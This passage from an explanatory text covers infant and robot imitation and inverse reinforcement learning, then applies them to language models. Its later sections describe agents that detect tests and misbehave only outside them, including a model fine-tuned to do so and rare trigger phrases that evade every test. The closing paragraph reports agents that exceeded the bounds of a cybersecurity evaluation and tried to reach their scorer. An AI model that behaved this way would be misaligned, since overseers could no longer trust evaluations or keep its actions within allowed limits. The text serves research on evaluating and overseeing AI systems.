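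Beisert and colleagues say their findings rule out the efficiency account, which goes a little too far. The adult in the blanket had spent several minutes playing with a ball without using her hands, at first by kicking it, so the infants may have taken the head touch as part of the same game. But defenders of the efficiency account would have to test this explanation.

Another explanation is that infants, who put their hands on the table when they lean forward, may copy an adult more readily if her hands are there too. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by Markus Paulus and colleagues in which infants often copied an adult who kept both hands on the table, even when she was holding a ball in each. However, the infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose posture did not match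 theirs. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) also argues that Paulus's results have other explanations.

Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children and found no significant difference in copying between visible and covered hands. Their laboratory study could have missed a moderate effect because only ten children in it saw the visible hands. The experimenter also did not pretend to be cold, so her reason for covering her hands may have been less obvious. Several laboratories have found that the blanket reduces copying, but the reason is still unclear, so the lamp experiment is weak evidence that infants judge efficiency. This uncertainty does not affect the experiments with failed attempts.

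### Different bodies

Rao and colleagues describe a version of the dumbbell experiment in which the toy was too big for the children's hands. An adult tried to pull it apart by the ends and failed. The children did not copy his grip. Some held one end between their knees and pulled the other upwards, while others pushed outwards from the inside.

The underlying difficulty is deciding which of the imitator's states and actions count as the same as the demonstrator's when their bodies differ. Robotics researchers call this the correspondence problem. Rao and colleagues' chapter appeared in a book edited by Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, one part of which deals with this problem.

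Suppose a person whose upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long reaches for a cup with the elbow bent at a right angle. The person's hand is 42 centimetres from the shoulder. A robot whose two arm segments are each 20 centimetres long can copy the joint angles, but its hand will be only 28 centimetres from its shoulder. The robot cannot copy the position of the person's hand relative to the shoulder, because its arm is only 40 centimetres long. It can still copy what happens to the cup by rolling closer to the table.

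Whether a robot's action counts as the same as a person's depends on what the person wanted. A dance teacher may want the robot to match their joint angles, while someone laying a table will care where the cup ends up. Measuring the two bodies cannot show which of these matters, so a programmer who tells the robot to compare cup positions has already narrowed down the candidate goals.

### The imitator as a model of the demonstrator

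A robot that has learned to reach its own goals can use this knowledge to interpret others' behaviour. Verma and Rao, in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, built an imitator that uses its own learned model in place of the teacher's. It moves through a simulated maze of seven by seven squares with three possible goals. It can move in four directions or stay put, and sometimes slips into a neighbouring square.

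The imitator first practises on its own.

1. Start with no knowledge of what the actions do, and choose a probability α of exploring.
2. Pick a random starting square and a goal.
3. With probability α, choose a random sequence of actions. Otherwise, use the current model of the maze to find the sequence most likely to lead to the goal within a fixed number of steps.
4. Carry out the sequence and count where each action leads from each square. These counts update the model of the maze.
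5. If the sequence reached the goal, also count which action was taken in each square. These counts, kept separately for each goal, become the policy.
6. Lower α a little and return to step 2.

It then watches a teacher.

7. For each goal, calculate how probable the teacher's observed positions would be if the teacher followed the imitator's own policy for that goal. Allow for slips and for errors in the observations.
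8. Multiply each result by the prior probability of the goal, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
9. Choose the most probable goal and follow the policy for it.

Steps 7 and 8 resemble the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues, except that the imitator learns its planner from its own practice. In one test, the teacher made a detour and stopped before reaching the goal. The imitator still identified the goal and went there without the detour, much as the children in Meltzoff's study completed acts they had never seen.

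The imitator can also act while the goal is still uncertain. It weights its policy for each goal by that goal's probability and chooses its next action from the result. In another test, it kept moving in a sensible direction while the teacher was out of sight and caught up afterwards. Verma and Rao acknowledge that a humanoid robot would need an extremely large number of practice trials because it can move in many more ways.

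In *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015) used a similar method with a real robot arm. The robot practised pushing and placing a toy pear, a lemon and a miniature roast chicken, trying each action ten times from each starting position. It then observed where an object was before and after a person moved it, inferred the goal, and chose whichever of its own actions was most likely to achieve it.

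Copying the goal rather than the action helped most with the pear. If a person picked up the pear and placed it somewhere, a robot that copied the action would succeed 22.5% of the time, while one that copied the goal would succeed 67.5% of the time. If the person pushed the pear, both robots would succeed 67.5% of the time, because pushing was already a good choice. Chung and colleagues calculated these rates from what the robot had learned while practising and did not measure them in new attempts.

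The inference in this task was easy because there were only three possible goals (the left side of the table, the right side and off the table) and the robot saw where the object ended up. The test therefore shows the benefit of choosing one's own means much more clearly than an ability to infer goals. If the person had accidentally knocked the pear off the table, the robot would probably have taken that for the goal.

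### Learning from a blindfold

Chung and colleagues' other test gives a better idea of how far an imitator can rely on its own experience. Twelve-month-old infants turn to look where an adult's head is pointing, even if the adult is blindfolded. In an experiment by Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks, most infants stopped doing this after wearing an opaque blindfold themselves, but infants who had worn a blindfold with a window in it continued.

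To reproduce this, Chung and colleagues trained 60 simulated agents to turn their heads towards objects. A third of them also practised blindfolded and learned that no head movement would let them see the object. When these agents watched someone in a blindfold, they applied what they had learned and inferred no particular goal. The other agents followed the person's head. The results had the same pattern as the infants'.

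An imitator can therefore allow for a constraint it is not currently under if it has experienced that constraint before and can tell that the demonstrator is under it. The researchers helped the simulated agents with both by giving them a separate variable for wearing a blindfold and telling them when the other person had one on. Without that variable, an agent would have had to discover that the cloth over someone's eyes was relevant.

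### Re-enacting what the demonstrator does

Dindo, Chella and colleagues, in *Learning Problem Solving Skills from Demonstration*, also use the imitator's experience, in their case to learn pairs of small models. In each pair, a forward model predicts what an action will do, and an inverse model gives the action needed to reach a particular state. During a demonstration, the system runs these pairs in simulation and ranks them by how well they explain the observations. It stores the key states as a sequence of subgoals. If it cannot explain a change, it proposes a new model.

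They tried this on a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes blocks to given positions. The system first made random moves. After 50 practice trials it correctly predicted the results of its actions in 37.5% of the test states, and after 300 trials of at least 100 moves it predicted all of them. Nine doctoral students from the researchers' laboratory then demonstrated solutions and graded the system's attempts at similar puzzles. More than 80% graded it above 6 out of 10. Without grades for a system that had practised but seen no demonstrations, it is hard to tell how much this one learned from watching.

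The system also had little need to infer the students' goals. The researchers gave it a list of actions, an initial set of goals and a score based on how far the blocks were from their targets. Every player in Sokoban can make the same moves, so there was no correspondence problem either. The demonstrations could teach it useful steps towards a goal it already had.

### Copying states without seeing actions

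Verma and Rao's imitator sees the teacher's positions but not actions, and Chung and colleagues' robot sees only where an object starts and finishes. This helps when the teacher and the imitator have different bodies, because the actions of a human arm may have no equivalent in a robot. It also helps when the demonstration is a video, which shows where a hand goes but not the commands to its muscles.

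Adversarial imitation can work the same way. A programmer can show the discriminator only features that both bodies share, such as the height and speed of the hand, and leave out the actions. The learner then has to find which of its own actions produce similar features. Nobody has to match the two sets of actions, but someone still has to choose the features. The learner also copies what the demonstrator did rather than what the demonstrator wanted. If every demonstration showed a hand dropping beads beside a cylinder, a learner that matched the demonstrations perfectly would drop its beads there too.

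Some demonstrations may show states that the learner cannot reach. One remedy is to weight each demonstration by how likely the learner's body would be to produce it. A robot that can't jump would then give little weight to someone jumping over a puddle, and learn from the people who walked round it. This is sensible for copying movements, but it may discard useful evidence about goals, since the jumper and the walkers all wanted to get past the puddle with dry feet. If everyone in the recordings jumped, the robot would have almost nothing to learn from.

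### Weighing a goal against a movement

Children sometimes copy a movement and sometimes only its result. Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, represent this as a choice among actions with three scores:

Q = λ_B Q_B + λ_E Q_E + λ_I Q_I.

Q_B measures how much the imitator prefers an action regardless of the demonstration, for example because it takes little energy. Q_E measures how well the action reproduces the final state of the demonstration. Q_I measures how well it serves the demonstrator's most probable goal, which the model infers by Bayesian IRL. The weights λ add up to one. A goal may include how something is done, such as lighting the lamp with the head, as well as a state, such as the lamp being on.

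In the lamp experiment, this model copies the head touch more often when the adult's hands are free. Suppose an infant initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the adult specifically wants to use her head, and a 90% chance that she only wants the light on. With her hands free, she would use her head 95% of the time if that were part of her goal, and 5% of the time if she only wanted the light on. By Bayes' rule, seeing her use it raises the probability that the head is part of the goal from 10% to 68%. If her hands are occupied, she would have to use her head in both cases, so the probability stays at 10%.

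As Lopes and colleagues point out, the infant needs only to notice that the adult had a choice, and does not need to think that the head works better than the hand. But the infants who were used to the blanket copied the head touch even though the adult had no free hand, which is a problem for this explanation too.

The model can also represent what the imitator does not know. In a study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, a demonstrator pushed a stick into the top of a box and then into the front to get a reward. Only the second step was necessary, and observers could see this if the box was transparent. Children aged three and four usually copied both steps with either box, while chimpanzees tended to skip the useless step when they could see inside. In the simulation, an imitator with an opaque box does not know that the front hole is enough, so it always copies both steps. With a transparent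 box, it copies the useless step more often as λ_I increases.

Lopes and colleagues therefore describe children as having a higher λ_I than chimpanzees. But they chose the weights to reproduce the behaviour, and the model does not explain why children care more about copying a step that does nothing. Children may want to please the adult, or they may suspect that the step has an effect they cannot see.

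### When the imitator is a poor substitute

In the simulation of the lamp experiment, the researchers removed "use hand" from the list of actions available to the adult in the blanket. If the simulated infant had assumed that the adult could do everything the infant could, it would have concluded in both conditions that using the head was probably part of the goal.

The other methods face the same difficulty because they implicitly use the imitator's own policy as a model of the demonstrator. The imitator then does not have to work out how somebody else makes decisions, and the method works well if the imitator would do roughly the same in the demonstrator's place. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since the assumption that the demonstrator resembles the imitator comes from outside the observed behaviour.

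A robot that infers a person's goal from what it would do itself can be confidently wrong when their bodies differ. Suppose a robot on wheels sees a person enter a building and turn towards the stairs. The person may be going upstairs or to a storeroom beside the stairs, and the robot initially thinks these equally likely. The robot would head for the lift 95% of the time to go upstairs, and for the stairs 95% of the time to reach the storeroom. It therefore concludes that the person is going to the storeroom with a probability of 95%. If people who are going upstairs take the stairs 80% of the time, the correct probability is 54%.

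The robot could correct this by planning with the person's body instead of its own. A motion planner, a program that looks for collision-free paths, can also help separate intended results from incidental ones. Suppose a cook slides a bread board aside and then puts a kettle on the hob. If the planner finds no comfortable path for the kettle with the board in place, the cook probably moved the board only to clear the way. If there was plenty of room, the board's new position may be part of the goal. But the planner needs the dimensions of the cook's arm. A robot with a thinner arm might find a path over the board that the cook's elbow could not follow, and wrongly conclude that the board's new position was part of the goal.

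Differences in knowledge are harder to see than differences in bodies. Suppose a visitor opens three kitchen drawers and takes a pair of scissors from the third. A robot that already knows where the scissors are would have gone straight to that drawer, so it may conclude that opening the other two was part of the task. To avoid this mistake, the robot needs a model of what the visitor knew, even if its model of its own actions is perfect.

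Even an imitator with the same body and knowledge as the demonstrator can copy only the outcomes it can represent. Chung and colleagues' robot divides the table into left and right. If a person carefully placed the pear next to the lemon on the left, the robot would put its own pear anywhere on the left and count this as a success. More practice with its arm would make it better at moving the pear to the left, but it would still not infer that the person wanted the two fruits together.

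## AI systems as the observed agents

Sometimes the observed agent is a trained AI system whose makers want to know what it is trying to achieve. Such a system is in some ways much easier to study than a person. An experimenter can run it thousands of times from the same starting point and change a single word of its instructions between runs. A language model, which writes text one word or part of a word at a time, also calculates a probability for every possible next word. These probabilities are its exact policy for any prompt the experimenter tries.

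The makers also know the training signal. Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate program, the reward model, scores replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, which discourages the model from changing more than it needs to. If training reached the exact maximum, the probability of each reply would be proportional to

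(its probability before training) × exp(R/β),

where R is the reward for the reply. The model would then be a noisy optimiser that starts from its old habits. Suppose it used to give a polite and a rude reply equally often and now gives the polite one 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the polite reply must earn 0.5 × log 9, or 1.1, more than the rude one.

Training may stop well short of this maximum, so there is no agreed decision rule to use in the demonstrator model. Much of what a language model writes may also be habit from its initial training to predict human text.

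Knowing the training signal isn't enough to determine what the model learned from it either. A model rewarded for avoiding toxic language may have learned to avoid insults, to avoid a list of words, or to change the subject. All three could have led to the same rewards in training.

### Recovering the reward of a language model

Two studies have tried to recover a reward that the researchers themselves used in training. They share this outline:

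1. Choose a reward, such as a toxicity classifier that gives higher rewards to less toxic text.
2. Train a language model on it with RLHF.
3. Pair replies from the trained model with replies from an untrained or earlier version.
4. Convert each reply into a list of numbers, using a language model's internal representation of the text.
5. Find a weighted sum of these numbers that gives the trained model's replies the higher reward.

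The earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. On a test set of 500 sentences, half of them toxic, the rewards recovered from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and those from the larger model classified 89% correctly.

These scores were slightly higher than those of the true reward. That is good for a toxicity filter but complicates a test of IRL, because an accurate copy of the training reward would also reproduce its mistakes. The scores measure agreement with the sentences' labels rather than with the reward used to train the model.

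In a preliminary demonstration with sentences such as "The neighbour is pleasant", Joselowitz and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge of the reward. They used only the non-toxic outputs of the trained model and only the toxic outputs of its predecessor, a selection that an observer could not have made without already knowing that the reward concerned toxicity.

They then used the recovered rewards to retrain language models. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

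| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging, but the one for the larger model provides little evidence, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

A lot of ambiguity remained. The search for weights on the smaller model produced 60 candidate rewards, one after each pass. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but disagreed about the size of the rewards. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, while others gave large bonuses for harmless text. Because a single classifier produced the training signal, this spread reflects what the observer doesn't know. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see it as a strength, since the candidates might reflect different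 human preferences. The eight candidates also come from a single search, so they are unlikely to cover all the rewards that fit.

### A distribution over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to represent this ambiguity directly. They treat a whole reply, about 20 words or word parts long, as a single action. This rules out potential shaping, because there is no later state to cancel the added reward, but it also leaves out any goal that takes several exchanges to achieve.

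Each weight starts with a normal prior centred on zero. The probability that the trained model's reply is better than the other one is

1/(1 + exp(−α × difference in reward)),

with α fixed in advance. As with the commuter's dislike of delay, the choices themselves do not determine the scale of the weights, which depends on the prior and on α.

Bou and colleagues tested seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text by 1.3 standard deviations for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 1.8 for one with 8 billion. They also tried a reward model for helpfulness, a vaguer quality, as the true reward. The recovered reward then picked the right reply in 72.5% of pairs for the smaller Llama model and 72.9% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing.

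To reduce the ambiguity, they split the data into five batches and used the result from each batch as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by summing the log variances of all the weights. For the smaller Llama model, this total was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the sequence of five. Because the total covers many weights, the change in each one is much smaller. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%.

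Exact Bayesian updating would also give the same posterior distribution whether the data arrived together or in batches. If both procedures used the same pairs, the extra narrowing would come from the approximation, not the evidence. Either way, a narrow distribution shows only that the observer has become more certain about the weights, assuming a linear reward and a fixed α.

Bou and colleagues also found that uncertainty about a reply's reward rose almost perfectly with the reply's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). This is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance of the reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight. Because the features are centred on the training data, this sum grows with distance almost automatically.

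The most informative test was to train the original model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off. With rewards from later batches, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the replies stayed fluent. Training pushes a model towards replies that were not in the original pairs, so it can reveal errors that a test on similar pairs would miss.

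Both studies compare the recovered reward with the training signal, and neither has an independent record of what the model learned to pursue. When Joselowitz and colleagues applied their method to a badly trained model, accuracy fell to 50%. They read this as a sign that the training had failed, and they were probably right, since they knew how the training had gone. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model could not tell whether low accuracy meant that the training had failed, that IRL had failed, or that the model had learned a different goal.

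### Measuring whether there is a goal

An IRL method returns a reward even if the system has no goal, so an observer might first ask whether it is useful to describe the system in terms of goals. *Agents and Devices* compares describing a system as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs with describing it as an "agent" that optimises a function. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description given the system's behaviour.

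In a simplified version, suppose a program makes ten decisions with four options each. If it is a device, all of the roughly one million combinations are equally likely. If it is an agent, it has one of ten goals, and each goal determines every decision. Decisions that all serve one of these goals are then about 100,000 times as probable under the agent description. The result depends heavily on the two priors. An observer who allowed a million goals, one for each combination, would find no evidence either way.

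MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. They start from a known utility function U, which plays the part of a reward. For each average utility that the system could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it, using the same causal entropy as maximum-entropy IRL. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, comes from whichever of these policies predicts the system best. For a single decision with k options, it is

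MEG = max over q of E[log q(a|s) − log(1/k)],

where q is one of these policies and E is the average over what the system actually does. A score of zero means that U predicts no better than a uniform guess.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left half the time and on its right the other half, and then chooses a side. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese |
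|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes either way at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. This mouse would score 0.69 for the utility function "be on the left". The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it, because the policies include those that get less cheese than chance would. The measure therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it.

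For any deterministic system, some utility function fits its behaviour perfectly, as with rewards in IRL. A high score is therefore much more informative when the function is simple and was proposed in advance. Even then, the goal may only be useful for predicting what the system does, just as the goal of reaching a magnet is useful for predicting how iron filings move.

### When the agent can detect a test

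People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, but tests of AI systems may be unusually easy to recognise. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses a theorem with three assumptions to argue that passing a finite set of tests can never identify the objective of an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

1. The tester sees behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
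2. The agent's policy may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. At least two of the possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in all the tested situations and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's replies. These probabilities are the same at every step under both objectives, so the records have the same distribution, and no way of scoring them can distinguish the two objectives.

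The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already states that the tests don't separate the objectives. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that a finite test guarantees that such objectives exist, unless something constrains behaviour outside it. The theorem would therefore hold even for an agent that could not detect tests. Detection matters because it makes the troublesome objectives more plausible. An agent that can detect tests can follow a simple policy, "behave well when this looks like a test", instead of a contrived one such as "behave well except in these 4,000 untested situations".

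He also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to follow such a policy. The model complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt implied the same intent. The result shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, but not how often it does so unintentionally.

The signal also limits how much the agent's behaviour can change between a test and ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro proves that if the two are equally likely and the signal carries I nats of information about which one the agent is in, the probability of any kind of behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I).

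Suppose a clue about whether the agent is being tested is right 60% of the time. It carries 0.020 units of information, so the agent's rate of misbehaviour can differ between real use and tests by at most 0.20. An agent that misbehaves whenever the clue points to real use will do so in 60% of real cases and 40% of tests, and the testers will soon notice. A rarer clue is more dangerous. If a phrase never occurs in tests but occurs in one real conversation in 20, it carries only 0.018 units, yet an agent that misbehaves only when it sees the phrase passes every test.

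### Interventions and internal evidence

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem using agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails line the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in ordinary use they are there only half the time. Three agents pass the tests. One avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third aims to save steps and takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails.

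A tester could remove the guardrails from some layouts while leaving the lava in place, much as an experimenter applies a disturbance. The first agent would still cross safely, but the other two would not. To tell those two apart, the tester could make the shortcut as long as the bridge. The agent that wants to save steps would then have no reason to risk the shortcut, but the agent that can't find its way without guardrails would still go wrong. These comparisons are easy to run because the tester can reset the environment exactly.

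These interventions only add more finite tests, so the theorem still applies. An agent that recognised tests by some other sign, such as the date, might pass them all. But interventions can rule out particular explanations, and making tests resemble ordinary use reduces the information the agent could act on. The theorem also doesn't imply that the remaining explanations are equally probable. A tester with good reason to think one of them is unlikely can still draw a conclusion, though that reason has to come from outside the test results.

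The theorem covers only inputs and outputs, so it does not apply to evidence from inside the system. A tester who found that the third agent calculates the density of guardrails and uses that number to choose its route could predict the shortcut without seeing it. Santos-Grueiro considers such evidence a possible way around the theorem, but notes that nobody has yet solved the problem of showing that an internal feature represents robust alignment and not a superficial rule or a habit peculiar to tests. As with Alice's poker program, the observer must also establish what the internal variables represent.

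An AI system's written reasoning can reveal its beliefs and plans, but the system also produces that reasoning, and may write it differently when it expects a reader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of actions and reasoning to explain why OpenAI agents had exceeded the bounds of a cybersecurity evaluation. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents, judging that about 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the program that scored them and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that these two motives were often hard to separate and that it did not check the classifications carefully. The agents could already produce the required answers, but their reasoning showed that they wrongly thought the scorer would check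 how they had obtained them. An observer who saw only their actions and assumed that their beliefs were correct might have concluded that they didn't care about passing.
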